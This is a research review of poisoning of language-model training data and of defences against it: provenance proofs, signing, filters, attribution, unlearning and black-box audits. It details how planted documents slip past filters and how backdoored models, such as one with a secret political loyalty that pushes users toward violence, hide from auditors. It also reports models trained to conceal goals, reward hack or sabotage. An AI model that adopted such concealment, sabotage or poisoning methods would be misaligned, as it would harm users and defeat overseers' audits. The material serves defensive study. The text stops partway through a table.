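Re-running 44 training segments chosen at random gives a 99% chance of including a faked one if a tenth of the segments are faked, but only about a 4% chance if one in a thousand is. Even when a faked segment is re-run, the difference made by a few planted documents might be too small to distinguish from rounding error.

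*SciCheck* (November 2026) improves the random draw of segments to audit. The developer first commits to its checkpoints by posting their Merkle root on a public ledger. The draw then uses a number that didn't exist at that point, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, so the developer can't prepare only the segments that the auditor will check. After the draw, the developer can delete the checkpoints that the auditor doesn't need. Each checkpoint of a model with 13 billion weights takes up at least 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

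The developer must show the auditor its data, code and weights, and the auditor needs hardware that can roughly reproduce the run. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, because that data doesn't exist in advance. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so the proof would leave out a large part of a chatbot's training.

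An honest developer whose data included 250 planted documents would pass a check that it trained on the data it claimed, because it did. An auditor could still use the proof to test a published training-data summary, and investigators searching for a trigger would know they had the right dataset.

### Checking every step

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower problem, in which an employee tells the auditor that the data is clean but secretly trains on something else. After each training step, the trainer reports the new weights and the batch of text it says it used. The auditor starts from the weights before that step, freezes most of the model and retrains only the last layers on the declared batch. If the result is too far from the reported weights, the auditor rejects the step.

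A check was up to three times faster than the training step, so checking every step adds roughly a third to the computing time at best. The researchers tested the checks while fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. For most of them, checking the final layer was enough to show that 10% of a batch was poisoned. For the exception, a Llama model, the poisoned share had to reach 50% unless the auditor checked a few more layers. Hiding three extra poisoned steps more than tripled the gap in the weights, which made the cheating easier to detect.

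Ten per cent is a large dose when one of the 1,680-token documents planted in Souly's experiments would fill about 0.3% of a batch the size Choi's team used. The method also requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware. It is poorly suited to LoRA, the usual type of adapter, because the auditor retrains layers that LoRA leaves unchanged. Nobody has shown that it works for pretraining.

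A trainer could also supply a mathematical proof, so that the auditor doesn't have to retrain anything. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The proof shows that each fine-tuning step used examples from a dataset the trainer had committed to. For one LoRA step on a single block of a model, the paper estimates that the proof would cover a few million equations and take less than a second to check. Producing the proof takes much more computation, and a real model has dozens of blocks and may need thousands of steps. Choi's team had judged cryptographic proofs of a full training run impractically slow.

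### Letting the hardware vouch for the run

Some processors and graphics cards can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner and other software can't read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the program before it starts. The chip then signs that hash, along with a fresh random number from the person checking, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The checker compares the hash with that of the expected program and verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If the program is a training script that also records the hashes of its data and of the finished weights, the signed report ties the model to the data. The checker doesn't have to repeat the training, and the data stays private.

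The checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer, and anyone who extracted a chip's key could forge reports. The training script could also run exactly as written and still train the model on poisoned documents. The US National Security Agency, writing with agencies from four countries, recommends such protected areas for processing AI data (NSA, 2025). CoSAI treats combining them with model signing as a subject for future research.

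Attestation may be more useful for running models than for training them. People who use a closed model receive only text, so they have no file to hash. Sharif writes that no system in commercial use signs each answer in a way that links it to a model version and its training data. A server with a suitable chip could send a signed statement of which weights it had loaded, and customers would notice if the provider swapped them. Eclypsium altered weights through another device, which protected memory should make harder.

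### Who signs models, and what governments advise

Until recently, hardly anyone signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that developers signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes they made on Hugging Face in 2023, or 0.06%. Of those signatures, 76.1% were invalid. The researchers couldn't tell why, because Hugging Face shows only whether a signature is valid. These signatures covered changes to a project's files, so they gave less assurance than a signed manifest does.

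Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format, and says it was the first major model platform to do so. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia made that signature, so a successful check shows that the files are the ones Nvidia published, but not that they match Meta's release. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental.

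OpenSSF describes a model platform that checks signatures and displays the result, and also lets users run the check themselves. The display is convenient, but users who rely on it alone are trusting the platform. Nvidia's and IBM's models are a tiny part of what people download, since Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models in 2025. Signing costs almost nothing compared with training, so uptake is probably slow because few users demand it.

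Governments have mostly offered advice. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners advised organisations to sign their datasets, have each person who changes the data sign the new version, and keep the history in a database that accepts only additions. If the database fails its certificate check, they should stop the training run and look for changes. The agencies also suggest that buyers ask model providers to certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. Because this promise covers only known problems, a provider could honestly sign it while its data contained planted documents that nobody had found.

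The G7's list of May 2026 is voluntary. In July the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued new minimum contents for ordinary software bills of materials. These apply to AI software too, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, and replace an American list from 2021. The G7 entries are meant to be added to an ordinary bill. They include the tokenizer type but don't mention chat templates, so a supplier could fill in all 50 entries and leave out the chat template, a file that can change every answer.

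## Screening data before training

A signed and fingerprinted dataset can still contain planted documents, so a developer also has to examine the text. The usual pipeline does this in several steps, most of which developers built to improve the training text rather than to catch attackers.

### Sources and snapshots

The first step is choosing where the text comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from web pages, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. In the crawl they analysed, 23% of the pages with comment sections let people post without an account. Stripping comments would have stopped the attack they simulated, but it would also have removed a lot of informal writing, and it would not affect text on a site the attacker owns.

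Tampered text could also enter training data through chat logs. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on users' settings. Anyone with an account might therefore get text into the training data. Outsiders often can't tell how much such data a company uses. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no points on a question about which of its products supply the most of this data.

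The developer then freezes a copy of each source and records its hashes. The hashes reveal later changes, such as those that a buyer of lapsed domains could have made to the old image datasets. Graf's team would also compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, proposes a tamper-proof record of everything that enters training, which would expose an employee who secretly added a file. Its author suspects that the leading AI companies don't yet keep such a record.

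### Duplicates, quality and known topics

Removing duplicates catches an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times. It had no effect on Graf's planted comments, probably because the software compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page. Hu and colleagues used a language model to vary the topic and style of their planted documents, so few would have looked alike.

In Graf's experiment, pages then went through three kinds of filter. Simple rules on things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. The language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest. Overall, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all three filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with genuine comments. One page passed with a planted comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, because the quality filter scores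 how a page is written, not whether it is true. Graf's team also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The comments were short, so the score probably depended mostly on the rest of the page.

Safety filters look for subjects the developer has chosen in advance, and they can work well. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained a model on the rest. The model kept its general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it the removed material. A developer can't filter out a backdoor this way without knowing its trigger.

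Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which happens to remove some kinds of poisoned text. When Graf's team tried this, the gibberish used in one kind of attack survived in only 1.2% of documents, and an artificial trigger string survived in 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most odd strings but leaves most fluent false claims in place. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably also survive more often than an artificial string.

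### Asking a language model to judge

A developer can have a language model read each sample and flag anything suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning data. On a known backdoor with an odd trigger word, the model caught every poisoned sample and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. A simple count of unusually frequent words also caught every poisoned sample, with no false alarms.

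Their own attack was much harder to detect. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write brief answers to everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, but models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. The effect resembles subliminal learning, but it occurred even between models from different developers.

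The researchers then told the judge the target and exactly how the attack worked, which no real defender would know. It still flagged less than 6% of the samples. GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered pro-Catholic data named Catholicism in 66% of its answers to questions about its favourites, compared with 64% when the researchers had instead deleted a random tenth of the data. Having another model paraphrase every answer in the training data lowered the rate to 44%.

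This attack requires a large share of poisoned data. In the main experiments, every sample came from the biased teacher. The effect depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack is therefore a much greater concern for fine-tuning datasets bought from unknown sellers than for web data that includes strangers' comments.

Filters have also missed smaller amounts of poisoned data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples, written as ordinary questions and answers, with 5,040 good ones. Most versions of the filters they tried, which included a language-model judge, found none of the 100. Another method discards the examples that a model predicts least accurately. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that discarding half of the data this way removed 48% of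 the poison, no better than chance.

### A secret that never appears in the data

A filter can also fail because the planted behaviour isn't in the text. *Winter Soldier*, a paper by Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes how they taught models a secret that the training data never contained. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same method.

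The team chose a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret reply of one to ten more. They then used a model of their own to search for other texts with nearly the same effect on a model's weights as the secret would have. The measure was the cosine between two gradients, where a gradient lists how the model's error on a text changes with each weight:

```
maximise cos( gradient of the secret, gradient of the planted text )
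```

A cosine of 1 means that training on either text would change the weights in the same direction. Models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, trained from scratch on data containing these texts, learned to give the secret reply to the secret prompt. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and benchmark scores didn't noticeably change.

To test for the secret, the owner enters the prompt and checks whether the reply's tokens are among the 20 the model ranks as most likely. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has about one chance in 2,460 of being in the top 20. The largest model ranked so many of the reply's tokens in its top 20 that the probability of this happening by chance was below one in 10^55.

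A search of the training data for the secret would find nothing. But the planted texts were easy to spot. They were mostly strings of disconnected words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that further work could make the texts harder to spot. They also assumed that the owner knows which tokenizer the other developer uses.

So far, each of these attacks has a weakness that a defender could use. Bouaziz's texts look like junk, though they work in tiny amounts. Draganov's read well but have to make up much of the dataset. Hu's planted documents are few and fluent, but they contain the dangerous command, so a filter could search for it. That filter would also flag ordinary installation guides, which contain similar commands.

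### What a 90% filter achieves

The training data for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' 250-document study came to 260 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 260 million documents. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones:

```
poisoned documents left = planted × (1 − share caught)
clean documents lost    = clean × false-alarm rate
```

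If an attacker plants 250 documents, 25 get through the filter, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in that study. An attacker who plants 2,500 gets 250 through, enough for a working backdoor. The filter also discards about 260,000 good documents.

| Planted | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Clean documents lost | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90% | 0.1% | 260,000 | 25 |
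| 2,500 | 90% | 0.1% | 260,000 | 250 |
| 2,500 | 99% | 0.1% | 260,000 | 25 |
| 2,500 | 99% | 1% | 2.6 million | 25 |
| 25,000 | 99% | 1% | 2.6 million | 250 |

Catching more of the poisoned documents matters much more here than avoiding false alarms. Raising the share caught from 90% to 99% leaves a tenth as many poisoned documents in the training data. If false alarms rise tenfold as a result, the filter removes only another 0.9% of the clean text, which would matter little to a developer. But false alarms make the filter useless for warning of an attack. In the first row, it flags about 260,000 documents, of which 225 are poisoned, or one in 1,157, so someone reading the discarded documents would be unlikely to notice the attack.

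Planting more documents also takes more work. At Graf's rate of one page in 750, an attacker would have to comment on about 1.9 million pages to get 2,500 documents as far as this filter.

The arithmetic assumes that every planted document is equally likely to be caught. An attacker who can test drafts against a similar filter will submit only the ones that pass, so the share caught could fall close to zero. Forethought therefore suggests that companies might restrict who knows how their filters work. The figure of 100 is also specific to gibberish backdoors in models of up to 13 billion weights.

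### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If poisoned data gets through screening and users report a bad answer, the developer can try to find the documents behind it. Searching for matching words, as OLMoTrace does, misses documents that taught the behaviour in different words. Training-data attribution instead estimates how much each document changed the answer.

The most direct test would be to remove one document, retrain the model and ask again. For 260 million documents, that means 260 million training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that they calculate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight:

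```
influence of example z on an answer ≈ −g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)
```

*g*(z) is the gradient of the model's error on the example, and *g*(answer) is a list of how the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. *H* is a table of how the weights interact. The influence is positive if training on the example would make the answer more likely.

*H* has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, that is about 170 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applied one to models with billions of weights. According to *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), the computation required still limits such estimates on larger models, and methods that only compare gradients, which need less computation, suit those models better. In principle, comparing gradients should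 expose Bouaziz's planted texts, because the team designed them to match the secret's gradient, but an investigator would have to know the secret first.

Nobody knows which documents in a real training set caused a given answer, so researchers test attribution methods on bad data they planted themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed small sets of harmful examples, backdoors and false knowledge into clean data for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then scored each method by how many of its top-ranked examples were planted.

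Controlled tests of influence functions have given mixed results. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that influence functions pick out examples that are relevant on average but don't always have the property the researchers were looking for. The results varied with the behaviour, the size of the model and the approximation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates poorly matched what happened when researchers deleted the examples or changed their weight in training. A high score is a good reason to read a document, but doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

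*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one family of attribution methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever methods support their claim. For instance, a company accused of skewing its own model might pick a method that attributes the skew to outside websites.

### Removing the poison

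Retraining without the planted documents is the most reliable way to remove a backdoor, but also the most expensive. The developer may not have to find every planted document. If Souly's threshold holds, removing 200 of 250 would be enough to prevent the backdoor.

Rolling back to an earlier saved version works when the poison arrived late, for example in a fine-tuning set. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Rolling back helps much less when the poison is in the pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the training, so almost no checkpoint is clean. A checkpoint saved 40% of the way through would already have been trained on about 100 of them. Continuing from there on clean data might work, but it would mean redoing 60% of the training.

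Further training on trusted data takes less computing than retraining from scratch. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it has worked well against some attacks but doesn't protect against all. In Hu's experiment, the success rate of the strongest backdoor stayed between 91% and 93% through three stages of clean training.

Unlearning means training a model to drop a behaviour or piece of knowledge. If the developer has found the trigger, it can train the model to answer normally when the trigger appears. A good test result would show that this trigger no longer works, but a reworded one still might. Dubiński's team found that models that seemed to have stopped giving harmful answers still gave them when the question resembled the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* found that knowledge filtered out before training was harder to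 restore than knowledge suppressed afterwards, though it studied knowledge of a subject, not a backdoor.

When the attacker's trigger is unknown, Forethought suggests planting ten other triggers in the model and training them out, in the hope that the attacker's disappears too. This research proposal has no results yet. *IF-GUIDE* acts earlier, using estimates of how training examples influence the model to penalise harmful ones during training instead of just deleting them.

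### What developers say about their own screening

Commercial developers usually describe their screening in a sentence or two. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 system card for GPT-5 that its pipeline "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". It used the same sentence for GPT-5.6 in a document from August 2026. In its GPT-6 Astra summary, published the following month, OpenAI mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering, and says that screening for illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers.

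Anthropic named "deduplication and classification" among its methods for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as measures against illegal content. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which covers a later model, refers readers to the previous model's card for this information.

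The GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 summaries don't mention poisoning or include how much text the filters removed. The EU form has no questions about either. The companies may well do more than they publish, and Anthropic at least takes the threat seriously. In February 2026 it wrote that it expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed risky behaviors when optimizing narrow goals* (2026). In its own report, Anthropic also considers the possibility that a misaligned model could poison the training data of its successors.

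Outsiders could measure Dolma 3's filters because its developers published them. A company that wants to keep its filters private could still plant harmless test documents in its own pipeline and publish the share that got through. Buyers would then know what share of the test documents the filters caught, which they can't learn from a claim of "rigorous filtering". Forethought proposes similar exercises, in which one team plants poisoned data and another tries to find it.

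## Testing a model by its answers

The effects of poisoned text that gets past a developer's filters may still show in the finished model's answers. Anyone who can use the model can look for these effects with a black-box test, but the test has to include enough of the right questions.

| Test | What the tester does | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | Scores answers to a fixed set of questions | Damage to general ability, such as a flipped bit in memory can cause | Backdoors; errors confined to a few topics |
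| Paired prompts | Changes one detail, such as a nationality, party or organisation, and compares the answers | Skew for or against a group; a backdoor whose trigger is that detail | Skew that affects both versions alike; any trigger the tester didn't think to vary |
| Direct questioning | Asks the model whether it has a hidden aim | Behaviour that nobody trained the model to conceal | Concealed behaviour |
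| Automated auditor | Has a second model hold many conversations and report anything odd | Broad misbehaviour, such as flattery, sabotage or emergent misalignment | Behaviour that needs a very particular situation |

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a harmful behaviour appears in a share *p* of a model's answers. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To bring that chance down to 5%, a tester needs

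```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

A tester who runs *n* tests without seeing a behaviour can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. The tester therefore needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. The upload attempt by Alibaba's Qwen model happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, so a tester would need more than 300,000 calls to have the same chance of seeing it.

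Running 30,000 prompts is easy, but a person or a program then has to identify the bad answers. If a program wrongly flags one in every 1,000 sound answers, the tester gets about 30 false alarms and three real ones.

The rate also depends on which prompts the tester uses. Suppose one question in a million names the brand of ibuprofen that triggers the tampered copy's dangerous answer. A tester who sampled ordinary questions would need three million of them to be fairly sure of seeing that answer. A tester who suspected painkillers could ask once about each of 200 brands and almost certainly get it.

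### Paired prompts

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen used the same coding tasks with different customers to find the skews in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. Reusing the tasks makes a small skew easier to see, because the tester can ignore the tasks that went wrong for both customers or for neither. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the first customer's code had a flaw, and *c* the number in which only the second customer's did, the usual test statistic is

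```
z = (b − c) / √(b + c)
```

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for each of two customers, and 21.5% of the first customer's programs have flaws, compared with 18.5% of the second's. If the two samples were unrelated, a gap of at least 3 points would appear by chance about one time in eleven. If both customers set the same tasks, and 70 went wrong only for the first customer and 40 only for the second, *z* is 2.9, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in 240.

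Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the method to American politics. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether both replies were equally deep and helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the tested model refused. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would do badly on the first measure, even if every sentence was accurate.

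Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored between 94% and 97% for equal treatment. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic's models because they ran with a system prompt that tells them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

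Anthropic also used its own model as the judge, but this seems to matter less. GPT-5 agreed with its verdict on 92% of pairs, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Two models can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges differed most over Llama 4, and that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

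### What counts as politically neutral

A paired test doesn't require a definition of the political centre, because it counts a model as neutral if it treats both sides alike. This works well for essays and jokes, but less well when the facts favour one side. If one party's slogan rests on a false statistic and the other's doesn't, an accurate model should treat them differently, and a strict paired test would give it a lower score for doing so.

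Other testers use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses reference answers that the company wrote to its own standard of objectivity. The test covers 100 topics with five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Even OpenAI's reference answers score above zero, so a low score means little unless it is compared with theirs.

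OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. To be 95% confident of that, it would need to check at least 30,000 replies and find no signs of bias in any of them, but it doesn't give its sample size. The rate among political replies must also be higher, because most conversations aren't about politics.

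News coverage can also serve as a baseline for measuring political bias. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centre-leaning outlets, then measured whether the summaries were closer to left-leaning or right-leaning coverage. Most fell near the middle, although the better-written summaries leaned left. This method requires someone to decide which outlets are centrist, and an outlet that counts as centrist in one country might not in another.

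Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by its professor Andrew Hall and two coauthors that relied on the public to judge slant in models' answers. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt produced answers that more of them trusted. This is a reasonable way to find out whether people will trust a model, but a poor way to detect falsehoods, since readers may well see slant in a true statement they dislike.

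In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a 75-question Swiss political questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the national parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 referendums that Swiss voters had already decided. Earlier research had found models left of centre on abstract questionnaires, but this didn't predict how they voted on actual proposals. Two of the nine voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler reads this as aversion to change, which a test for only left or right lean would miss.

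When testing a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the tester can avoid most of these choices by asking the developer's original the same questions. Any bias that both share came from the developer. A difference between their answers is evidence that somebody changed the copy, though possibly for honest reasons.

### Why wording changes the result

A model's political lean can depend on the language and wording of the questions. In Barmettler's test, the share of votes that stayed the same across four languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that its models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and that charged liberal questions biased them more than charged conservative ones.

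Some of the apparent effect of wording is chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with various statements, using five wordings that meant the same thing. The model's verdict changed at least once in 274 of 1,600 cases (17.1%). In a smaller comparison of 320 cases, three different wordings changed the verdict in 10.5% of cases on average, while repeating one wording three times changed it in 6.25%. So more than half of the instability would have occurred without any change in wording. With only eight models, the extra effect of wording could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 9 percentage points.

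The model may also adjust its answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six leading models three standard political questionnaires and found a left lean on all three. It argues that such scores mix the model's own tendency with its guess about what the questioner wants to hear. If so, a model could answer a researcher with a questionnaire quite differently from a voter asking about taxes. A careful tester would report results for several wordings, several apparent askers and a repeated-prompt control, and treat a score from a single questionnaire as very rough.

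### Asking the model directly

The easiest test is to ask a model whether it has been altered. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 test models, each a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. It reports that, before any training in concealment, about 9% of answers disclosed the behaviour if the models had learned it from example conversations, and about 51% did if they had learned it from documents describing it. The stronger of two kinds of concealment training cut these rates to about 1% and 2%.

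A model that confesses only 1% of the time would still produce a confession in about 300 attempts, but models also confess to things nobody trained them to do. When Lamerton and Roger (2026) questioned models about secret loyalties, a judging model flagged 106 answers as admissions, and a human check found that only 71 were real. An investigator who didn't already know the answer would have had no easy way to tell which.

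### A loyalty to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the hardest test so far of black-box auditing against a narrow political backdoor. Lamerton and Roger altered Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights so that they secretly favoured one politician, whom the paper doesn't name. If a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved normally.

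The training set held 60,237 invented conversations. Some showed the wanted behaviour, and others were counter-examples in which the user was only frustrated or supported a different politician, and the model refused. The researchers also penalised changes to the model's answers on ordinary conversations. The table gives the results on new conversations and the highest detection rate among five questioning techniques once auditors knew the politician's name. The last three models learned from datasets in which most conversations were harmless.

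| Model | Fired in matching conversations | Fired for a user without extreme intent | Fired for another politician | Best detection, name known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 17% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% | 13% |
| 7 billion, no counter-examples | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% | 10% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poisoned | 61.5% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
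| 7 billion, 6.25% poisoned | 64.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poisoned | 55.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The counter-examples made the loyalty far more selective. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty for about one in five of the wrong users or politicians, which would give a tester many more chances to notice it.

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. At the lowest level, they knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they knew to look for a secret loyalty, and at the third they also knew what kind of user triggered it. At the fourth, they knew the politician's name but not the kind of user. The techniques included asking direct questions, writing the opening of the model's reply for it to continue, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation.

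At the first three levels, no technique found anything in any model. Each result comes from only 30 answers, so the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The first four models in the table gave 1,800 answers at those levels without a hit, so if it is fair to pool them, the rate is below about 0.2%. When the auditor knew the name, the highest detection rate was 17% (five answers in 30), which came from asking the 7-billion model outright.

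Knowing the trigger didn't help because the model refuses an extremist who supports any other politician. An auditor who plays such a user gets the expected refusal until they happen to name the right politician.

The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing program from Anthropic that has one model converse with another and uses judging models to score the results. They ran 20 audits of each model at each level. The scores of altered and unaltered models were hard to tell apart until the researchers gave Petri both the name and the kind of user. In the audits with both details, human readers saw the loyalty in 40–50% of conversations with the three main models. They also saw loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations with the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model, which apparently goes along with extreme requests regardless of who benefits.

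An auditor could in principle test every combination of politician and situation and compare the results. With 100 politicians, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 100,000 conversations. When Lamerton and Roger swapped four other politicians into the best-informed audit of the 7-billion-parameter model, the detection rate was 18% for the right politician and 4–8% for the others, so the comparison works if the right politician is on the list.

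Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset for how concerning they were as training data. When 12.5% of the dataset was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. A sample of 100 at 3.125% would hold about three poisoned conversations, so Haiku probably missed most of them, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. Users of a finished model rarely have the training data this method needs. Lamerton and Roger also accept that subtler poison could evade it, and Draganov's team had already shown that a judging model missed nearly all of their poisoned data.

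Keeping the loyalty secret made it harder to train and less reliable. In a comparison run, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after 896 training examples, while the loyalty needed the whole set of about 60,000 to fire 70% of the time. The loyalty also fired less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own, which made it harder to find but would also make it less useful to the attacker. Someone with more resources might do better, and nobody has yet run this test on a model as large as the ones most people use.

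### Audits that succeeded

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate a model that the company had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high marks from whatever grades the answers instead of doing what the user needs. Three of the four teams found the goal. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never revealed the goal under realistic conditions, but tools for examining its internal activity could.

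Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeats the exercise with AI auditors in place of people. A single auditor found the goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were those for looking inside the model and for searching its training data by meaning. In one run, the auditor saw signs inside the model that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Anthropic had developed the auditors on the same exercise, so 42% probably overstates their ability.

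The auditors in these exercises could therefore examine evidence that Lamerton and Roger's auditors couldn't. Their target was also easier to detect in one respect, because a goal that affects many ordinary answers leaves more evidence than one that shows only in answers to a particular kind of extremist.

Prior knowledge can make up for some missing access. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Anthropic's automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations based on roughly 700 scenarios. A researcher with two hours to read the results sorted all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless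 model.

The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but these barely changed the average scores. If 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 9 for misconduct and the rest score 1.5, the average rises only from 1.5 to about 1.58. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations one by one, which seems a good way to look for rare behaviour.

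Finding these saboteurs was easier than finding a hidden loyalty would be. Nobody had trained them to conceal anything, and one wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The researcher also knew that he was looking for saboteurs and whom they would target. Treutlein's team claim only that their audits would catch an overt saboteur.

AuditBench is a broader measure, because its 56 models vary in both the behaviour and how well they hide it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which chatted with each model and then made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri's team ran it 16 times for each model and set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right:

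| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
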